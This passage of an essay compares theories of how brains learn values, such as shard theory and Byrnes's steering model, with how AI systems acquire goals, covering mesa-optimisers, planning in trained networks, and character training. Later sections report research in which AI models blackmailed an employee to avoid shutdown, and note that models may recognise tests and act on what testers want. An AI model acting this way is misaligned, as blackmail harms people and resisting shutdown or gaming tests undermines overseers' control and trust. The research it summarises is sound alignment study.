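The woman's behaviour resembles hiding the Oreos, and the theories can explain it in the same ways. The man's case shows that a person can experience intense artificial happiness and still turn some of it down, so one exposure does not always overwhelm a person's other motives. We can't infer from these reports what a healthy person would do, because the patients were ill and had electrodes in different places. Frequent pressing may also reflect incentive salience more than pleasure.

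The imagined refusal may also come from ordinary caution about the unknown. Philosophers usually discuss a related case, Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the question and asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, roughly half chose to stay. If people refused to enter only because they valued real friends and real work, more of them should have wanted to leave. Attachment to a familiar life explains both answers. Pope's circuits would produce such an attachment, but so would caution about the unknown.

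### How closely are values tied to context?

A value function can take the situation as one of its inputs. It might give a slice of cake a value of 6 at a party and 1 after a large lunch. So people wanting different things in different settings doesn't favor shards over a single value function. The two theories' predictions differ more about what happens after someone learns something new. If the brain has one value for an outcome, changing that value in one setting should change it in others. If several shards learned about the outcome separately, some of them might not change.

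There is evidence for both. A single value function would explain why someone who hears that a brand of cheese is contaminated will avoid it at home, at work and in restaurants. But extinction of a learned response in one place often fails to carry over to another, which suggests many learned parts.

People also learn values relative to the alternatives. Suppose a person learns about one pair of options that pay out 80% and 60% of the time, and another pair that pay out 40% and 20%. On a single scale, the 60% option should beat the 40% option. But the person has learned the 60% option as the worse of its pair and the 40% option as the better of its pair, and may choose wrongly when the two appear together. In 2017 Tilmann Klein, Markus Ullsperger and Gerhard Jocham found that both people's choices in new pairings and activity in the striatum fitted this kind of relative learning. Herd mentions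 a similar effect in dopamine neurons. Four food pellets produce a large response if four is the most the animal has had in the experiment, but only about four tenths of that if it has recently had ten. Although Herd's proposal has a single critic, Herd concludes that people are not maximising any single quantity.

Some values depend very little on context. Filan, a vegan, pointed out to Pope that an abstract moral principle determines what he orders from a menu. Pope thought this was unusual and suggested that people learn to prefer consistency in their beliefs, which can extend a principle from one case to others. That is plausible, but an influence that applies at every meal, for reasons the person worked out elsewhere, is hard to distinguish from an ordinary general value.

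### Is there a common currency?

Many neuroscientists think that the brain compares options as different as a concert, a meal and a gift to charity by valuing them all on one scale, which they call a common currency. In 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people as they made choices involving snacks, small consumer goods and money. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, increased with the value of all three. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys that tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, whichever juice it was. Herd also cites a study that found a shared code for social and monetary rewards in the human striatum.

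However, a brain area that responds to the value of two things might contain separate neurons for each. In 2013, Daniel McNamee, Antonio Rangel and John O'Doherty looked at finer patterns of activity. In one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, different kinds of goods shared the same pattern for value. Lower down, food and consumer goods had separate patterns. This suggests that the brain has both value signals specific to one kind of good and a shared one.

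Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv challenged the idea that the brain represents economic values in their 2021 paper *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*. Economists infer value from choices, so anything in the brain that varies with choice, such as attention or readiness to act, can look like a value signal. People can also choose without values, for example by buying the same brand as last time or comparing two phones on battery life alone. Hayden and Niv propose that animals and people often learn directly which action to favor in a situation, without storing how good each option is. The results on relative learning fit this proposal, because a brain that learned only which option to pick from each pair would have no common scale for comparing options when the pairs changed.

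Evidence from brain damage somewhat supports a shared signal. In 2007 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah asked people which they preferred in pairs of foods, colors or famous people. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex contradicted themselves more often than other people did, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The area seems to help keep preferences consistent, even for things as different as colors and celebrities. It isn't necessary for having preferences, since the patients could still choose.

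A shared signal would fit Herd's critic and Byrnes's valence well. It wouldn't refute shard theory, because the signal could be the total of the shards' bids, which the planner has to combine somehow. If Hayden and Niv are right, that is a bigger problem for Herd's proposal than for shard theory, which began with influences on what a person does and relies less on a stored value for each outcome.

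### What does the genome supply?

Pope told Filan that Byrnes's approach is closely related to his own, and both think that the cortex learns most of its content. Shard theory also allows for some innate guidance towards food, friendship and so on. They disagree about how much specific machinery it takes to make a person care about others. Byrnes thinks it takes a lot, including separate innate drives behind guilt, sympathy and the desire for status. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus of rodents that control parenting and others that control aggression. Byrnes also mentions people with psychopathic traits, who can understand others very well but seem to lack some of the usual social drives, so general learning ability doesn't seem to be enough to make a person care about others.

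Pope points out that blind people have much the same moral values as sighted people, although their experience is very different and evolution probably never adapted the brain to blindness. He takes this as evidence that ordinary values are easy to learn from many kinds of experience. But shared innate drives are also an obvious explanation for the similarity, so this evidence supports Byrnes's view at least as well.

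A reader of the shard theory post raised a different objection, that political attitudes are partly heritable according to twin studies. Turner replied that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, though the genome is unlikely to contain any mathematics. Genes could influence both by changing how parts of the brain learn. The reply is convincing, but if it's right, we can't use heritability to tell which theory is right.

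### Does shard theory leave out self-control?

Some critics with a background in cognitive science think that shard theory describes conditioning well but neglects the rest of the mind. Past rewards influence what people notice. In a 2016 experiment by Brian Anderson and colleagues, colors that had once earned people money continued to distract them when the colors no longer mattered. But people can direct their attention deliberately. Someone who reaches for a carton of juice may remember that it belongs to a colleague and put it back. Like the sceptics about planning, the critics add that people get many of their long-term aims from others, without receiving any reward that could build a shard. They also doubt that shards could be as separate as the theory implies, because once a plan reaches conscious thought, all of a person's concerns can influence it at once.

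Pope answers that the situation that activates a shard can be a state of mind. For example, a person might have a shard that activates when they think rude thoughts and turns their thinking in a kinder direction. In the interview with Filan, he also accepted that the brain learns to assess thoughts and rewards some of them directly, much as Byrnes proposes. Deliberate control could then come from the same learning as everything else. A shard that uses the world model could also use a fact someone heard from a friend as easily as one they discovered themselves.

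These replies make shard theory more believable as an account of adults. They also bring it closer to Byrnes's model, which has one planner, learned assessments of thoughts and a process that combines them. Shard theory still differs in claiming that the learned influences stay partly independent. The critics' point about conscious thought is a good reason to doubt this claim for decisions that people think over, but a weaker reason to doubt it for quick ones.

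### Predictions that differ

Pope acknowledged to Filan that shard theory has mostly explained things that were already known. One of its few explicit predictions is that people have no natural fear of tall sunflowers, since no innate reward circuit responds to them. But nobody expected such a fear, so the prediction hardly tests the theory.

The theories differ more about what people would do to protect what they care about. Suppose a pill would replace a stamp collector's love of stamps with an equal love of birdwatching. The simplest theory with a single value function predicts that the collector would be nearly indifferent, because the pill would not change the total reward. In shard theory, the collector should refuse, because they would stop collecting stamps. If a museum promised to complete the collection, a shard that was about the stamps should count much less against the pill,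 but a circuit that aimed to be retained would still count against it, since the brain would stop using that circuit.

| Offer to the collector | Self-preserving circuits | Shard about stamps | One estimate of future reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love of stamps replaced, collection abandoned | Refuse | Refuse | Nearly indifferent |
| Love of stamps replaced, collection completed by a museum | Refuse | Much weaker objection | Nearly indifferent |

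In Byrnes's model, the collector's answer would depend on how the collector felt when imagining the change, so the model doesn't fit neatly into the table. Byrnes reports that he wouldn't mind losing his taste for chocolate, but would alter his brain if necessary to keep wanting to make the world a better place. He suspects the difference is whether a goal is directed at the outside world or is important to a person's self-image.

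There is some evidence that human values are one learned value function. In 2008 Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin found that young people were more reluctant to take drugs that would enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they were, such as kindness, than drugs that would improve their concentration. This counts against the claim that most circuits act to preserve themselves. People use their ability to concentrate all day, and if the claim were true, how much a circuit is used should affect their reluctance more than how central it is to their idea of themselves.

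A laboratory experiment could test how independent shards are. People would learn to earn the same unfamiliar drink in two very different settings, with different actions and different people present. The researchers would then make the drink unpleasant in one setting and test people in the other, both with time to think and under pressure. If a single value guided every choice, people should avoid the drink everywhere as soon as they knew it was the same drink. If they had learned two separate shards, those under pressure should keep choosing it in the setting where it was never made unpleasant.

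A habit could also produce that result, so the researchers would have to check whether people found a new way to get the drink when the practised action stopped working. If they did, their brains would contain a target that had survived a change elsewhere in their values, though a shared planner could still be pursuing it.

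## What can the brain tell us about goals learned by AI systems?

Pope, Turner and Byrnes wrote about the brain mainly to predict what goals AI systems will learn. As in the brain, training signals shape an AI system, and developers need to know whether it will learn the goals those signals were meant to teach. To draw lessons from the human case, they must first decide whether AI training corresponds to evolution or to learning within a lifetime. Evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Learning within a lifetime looks less discouraging, since many children whose parents reward kindness grow up fairly kind.

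### Evolution or a lifetime?

In AI training, the base optimiser is usually gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a network's weights to reduce its errors or raise its reward. Hubinger and colleagues compare gradient descent to evolution, and compare a mesa-optimiser inside a trained network to a human. Other writers extend the comparison to how quickly abilities grow. Human abilities grew slowly while they depended on evolution, then grew enormously within a few thousand years. An AI system's abilities might make a similar leap while its good behaviour failed to keep up, an idea known as the sharp left turn.

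Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. What an animal learns in its lifetime dies with it, and only a slight change in the population's genes reaches the next generation. Human culture changed this by passing on some of what people learned. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one update per generation. Even if culture passes on only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, that amounts to about 120,000 updates. The calculation treats an update to a brain and an update to a gene pool as equally informative. That is a guess, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to affect the argument.

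AI developers spend most of their computing power on training one large network directly, rather than running a learner for a billion steps, deleting it and making one small change to its design. Pope argues that to repeat what happened in evolution, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Pope still thinks AI progress could accelerate sharply through a different mechanism, for instance if AI systems did AI research.

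Pope's argument about goals is that comparing a hunter-gatherer with an office worker can't tell us how one trained system would behave somewhere new. Each brain learned in the surroundings it grew up in, so the two are separate training runs of the same kind of system, not one system that learned in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one.

This is right about learned desires but not about the circuits that determine reward. Evolution adjusted the human taste for sugar when sweet food was scarce, and the same circuits now operate where it is plentiful, so their signal no longer matches what it was selected for. The argument by Hubinger and colleagues also requires much less than a sharp left turn. One example is enough to show that a search for systems that do well by one criterion can find a system that pursues something else, though not how often gradient descent would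 find one.

Byrnes raises a different objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He breaks the analogy into three claims: an automated outer search finds an inner algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the search. He doubts that all three will hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and prefers to compare the genome with a program's source code.

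| In a person | In an AI system that plays Pac-Man |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that engineers wrote to train and run the system |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained player |

The table leaves out evolution because engineers design the learning algorithms in AI, as evolution did for the brain. Byrnes argues that engineers will keep doing this, since automated search works best for algorithms that need little computation and are too complicated to write by hand. For example, a search can test truck-recognition software millions of times, and nobody could write rules for every shape and color of truck. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks to run on a large cluster of computers but rests on a few simple principles. Similarly, engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied how birds fly instead of breeding machines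 for thousands of generations.

Large language models are the hardest case for this argument. They can pick up a new task from examples within one conversation, although nobody wrote that ability into them and their weights do not change. Byrnes accepted that OpenAI's early model GPT-3 could do something like this, but doubted that it was the kind of learning that general intelligence needs. A person who thinks about a problem for ten minutes depends in the last five on what they learned in the first five, and Byrnes compares a brain that could not keep learning to an amnesiac. Later language models make this reasoning less convincing because they solve long problems with fixed weights, partly by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. Wang and Kurth-Nelson had already shown on a small scale that training can produce a second learner, using a network that solved new bandit problems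 with its weights frozen.

Human lifetime learning is a better guide than evolution to the goals a trained AI system will learn, because lifetime learning and AI training both change a single learner directly through a long series of small updates. But Pope adds in a footnote that being more informative than evolution is a very low bar, and that he does not think lifetime learning is all that informative either.

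### What carries over from brains to networks?

Brains and AI systems learn in some similar ways, though the differences are large. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes DeepMind's 2013 program that learned to play Atari games as partly an echo of hippocampal replay and dopamine-based learning. Brains and language models both learn a great deal by predicting what comes next, and in both, training on an action in one situation makes similar actions more likely in similar situations.

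| | Human brain | Typical large language model |
|---|---|---|
| When it learns | Throughout life | Mostly before release, after which its weights stay fixed |
| What trains it | Prediction errors and many innate signals | Predicting text, then examples and rewards that developers choose |
| Where its architecture comes from | Evolution | Engineers, who borrowed little from the brain |
| Bodily needs | Food, water, warmth, sleep | None |
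| Language it learns from | Roughly 100 million words by the early teens | Trillions of words |

The first difference affects how to interpret a motive that outlives its reward. Learned desires in animals usually fade through extinction, which a network with fixed weights cannot undergo. Whatever tendencies the network had when training ended will remain in its weights, even if they no longer bring about anything its developers would reward. This persistence is no sign of an independent goal, since a thermostat's setting persists too.

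The training signals in brains and AI systems differ less than they seem to. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. According to the *Asterisk* essay, its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memorised song, but the same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. The innate system's signals thus depend partly on something the bird has learned. Developers of language models often do something similar when they train a second network to predict which answers people will prefer and use its scores as reward. But brains seem to have many more training signals. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its main centre for learning.

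It matters whether a system's architecture already contains a planner, as Byrnes thinks the brain's does. Ordinary language models have no built-in search routine, so any planning they do has to come from training, and a search routine and a goal could develop together.

Language models also have no equivalent of the rats that, when their salt levels dropped, suddenly approached a lever they had hated, because models have no bodily needs that could change how they value an outcome. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues did identify patterns of activity in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent 171 emotion concepts, and strengthening these patterns changed the model's behavior. However, the patterns tracked whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, including a user's or a fictional character's. They did not form a lasting mood, whereas a person's hunger persists when the conversation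 changes topic.

The most important difference between a child and a language model may be the amount and kind of data they learn from. A child learns from far fewer words, but also sees, touches and acts, and learns what it wants largely by getting things. A language model first learns about goals from descriptions of people's goals. It learns to continue a miser's speech as readily as a saint's, and its developers later train it to behave as one particular character.

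### A network that learned to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that had learned the game through 250 million moves. The network was built without a search routine or an explicit model of the game. It processed each position three times before moving, and earlier work had found that it played better with extra time to compute. It could have been planning or using a very good set of learned rules of thumb.

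The researchers required a planner to form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. They guessed that the network might store a plan as two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either fact could be "never" instead of a direction.

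To look for these facts, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity. A probe with only 160 adjustable numbers, given the activity for a single square, predicted the player's future moves there far better than a similar probe given only the board. The network therefore held information about its future moves that was not obvious from the position. When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

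The arrows also changed as the network computed. In one puzzle, the network first planned a short route for a box, dropped it because it would not work, and then planned a longer one. In other cases, it built several paths at once, forward from a box and backward from a target. The researchers could make the network form and carry out a different plan by altering the internal activity that represented the original one. The network began to form plans at the same stage of training as it began to benefit from extra computing time.

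This is much better evidence of search than the bandit tasks that Scholl and Shah argued about. It also counts against the idea that learning from reward can't produce a planner, which helps shard theory a little in its disagreement with Byrnes. It helps only a little because 250 million moves is far more practice than a child gets at any puzzle, and a brain that could inherit a planner wouldn't need to learn one from so much practice.

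It is less clear that the network is a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Bush and colleagues found that the network forms plans and, in some examples, abandons bad ones, but their definition of planning does not require a separate representation of the objective used to score the plans. As far as anyone can tell, the network's goal is the one it was rewarded for, which is getting boxes onto targets.

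A simpler network gives better evidence of a target. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied one that moved a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly redirect the mouse by changing the activity in those channels. So training had produced a pull towards the cheese and a pull towards the corner. Which was stronger varied by maze, and the researchers could move the target of at least one. This looks a good deal like two shards, but the control was only partial, and a pull towards a place doesn't require the network to predict where its moves will lead.

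Language models plan as well, at least over short stretches. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what happens inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it writes rhyming verse. Before starting a line, the model picks out words that could rhyme at the end of it, and these candidates shape the rest of the line. Like the stamp during the errand, a candidate word is a target that guides the model for a few words and is then no longer needed.

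Longer plans often appear in the reasoning that models write before they answer, but this record is becoming less complete. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers will increasingly have to look for plans in a model's internal activity, as neuroscientists do with rats. Unlike neuroscientists, AI researchers can record every unit and rerun the same moment as often as they like.

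### Does a trained character carry over to new situations?

Anthropic tries to give its Claude models a character, which it describes in a document called a constitution. In 2025 the company tested models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI reads in company emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4 models, blackmailed the employee. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this, and for training whose effects would extend beyond such dilemmas.

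They first tried the obvious approach, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do wrong in very similar situations. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of dilemma. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI declines in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
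| An AI declines and reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises people about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the last row's examples, the AI faces no temptation itself and only talks with someone who could get what they want by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. Surprisingly, this training worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about an AI in trouble, and the resulting model also did best overall on a broader audit of bad behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate went back up to 19%.

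Training the network on examples of good behaviour with little explanation had a small effect, even on very similar cases. This somewhat resembles people's habit of eating popcorn in a cinema, which did not carry over to a meeting room. Training that included reasons affected a wider range of cases, much as a moral principle determines what Filan orders in any restaurant. But the examples with reasons may simply have given the network more information about which character to play, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why their methods work.

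Another of their results has no close human parallel. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of these dilemmas when the AI in the story had a different name. Kutasov's team thinks the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. To change what models had learned about AI behavior, the team trained them on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, a large enough set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Even so, a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself.

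People also behave differently at work and at home, but an honest person is unlikely to commit blackmail just because they are given a new name or role. Having one body, one past, and friends who remember their promises helps keep a person's behaviour consistent. A language model has learned to write as many different characters, so its good behaviour can remain tied to one of them and not carry over to the others.

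How often this happens is uncertain. Lindsey is less optimistic than Kutasov's team, and writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov's team described the methods that generalised best, mostly in experiments on older models and with a limited set of tests.

Tests are also a context that can affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how well test results carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central question, since a model may recognise a test and act on what it thinks the tester wants. In one study, models that often reasoned about the test they were in respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Models that did better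 in the tests still tended to do better in use.

None of these results establishes that a model has honesty, for example, as a target. They are observations of behaviour, and a network that has learned how a decent character talks and acts could behave the same way. Persistence through further training would be stronger evidence. The effects of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction. Answering Allport's question would require a reward that pushed the other way. Kutasov's team does not claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encouraged cheating.

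In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Because he helped introduce the idea of mesa-optimisers, his view of current models is some evidence that training does not routinely produce a hostile planner, at least at present.

### What should AI researchers take from the brain?

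Byrnes recommends studying the innate circuits that produce reward. He expects AGI to have a learning system and a steering system roughly like the brain's, in which case its designers will have to decide what the steering system should reward. The *Asterisk* essay calls the value of such work the "sweet lesson" of neuroscience. It cites Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mouse has company again. An engineer could build a similar signal, but seeking company is not the same as caring how others are, and nobody yet has a full list of the circuits that lead a child from one to the other. The essay estimates that finding them would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

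Shard theory focuses on what the learner was doing and thinking about when reward arrived, and in what order. Pope thinks that a language model's values depend much more on its training data than on its architecture, and Kutasov's results fit this view well. They fit less well with the theory's account of reward, since much of the improvement came from training models to predict documents and stories.

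It is also reasonable to infer very little about AI systems' goals from brains. In 2019, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued for what he called the "bitter lesson", that simple general methods with a lot of computing power beat hand-crafted designs, including those inspired by the brain. The *Asterisk* essay grants that if language models can reach the highest levels of capability without learning continually, Byrnes's model has little to offer AI safety. Researchers can also experiment on AI systems directly, in ways they could not with children. Kutasov's team, for example, compared many versions of the same model that differed only in their training.

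For today's language models, such experiments are a better guide than any analogy with the brain. The brain matters more for systems that learn continually from reward, because it is the only system of that kind known to have come to care about things like honesty. The experimental methods used to study brains may carry over to AI more easily than the theories. A researcher could train an AI agent to collect coins, teach it separately that the coins are now worthless, and see whether it stops without first collecting any of the worthless coins, as Adams and Dickinson did with rats and food.
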